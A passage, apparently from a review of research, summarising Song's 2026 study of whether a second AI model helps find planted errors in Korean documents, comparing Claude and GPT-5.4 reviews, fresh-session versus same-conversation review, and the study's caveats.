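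Planted errors avoid most of this difficulty. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 documents and programs in Korean, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In one comparison, Claude reviewed them in a fresh session and found 56 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64 with the same instructions. They found 35 of the same errors, more than the 24 or so expected if they had found errors independently. The two models therefore tend to miss the same errors, but each also found many that the other missed. Together they found 85, while two reviews by Claude together found 64.

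The advantage may come more from GPT-5.4's skill than from its being a different model. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work.

Song's data also weaken the advice in Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review*, that a model should review its work in a fresh session. After Song excluded one set of reviews of uncertain origin, review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6% and review in the original conversation had 27.1%, not a significant difference. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. Repeating a review in the same conversation may therefore add false alarms without finding more errors.

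These results are uncertain, partly because Song could not check the Claude reviews against raw model output. Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best set. The automatic scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of its reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.
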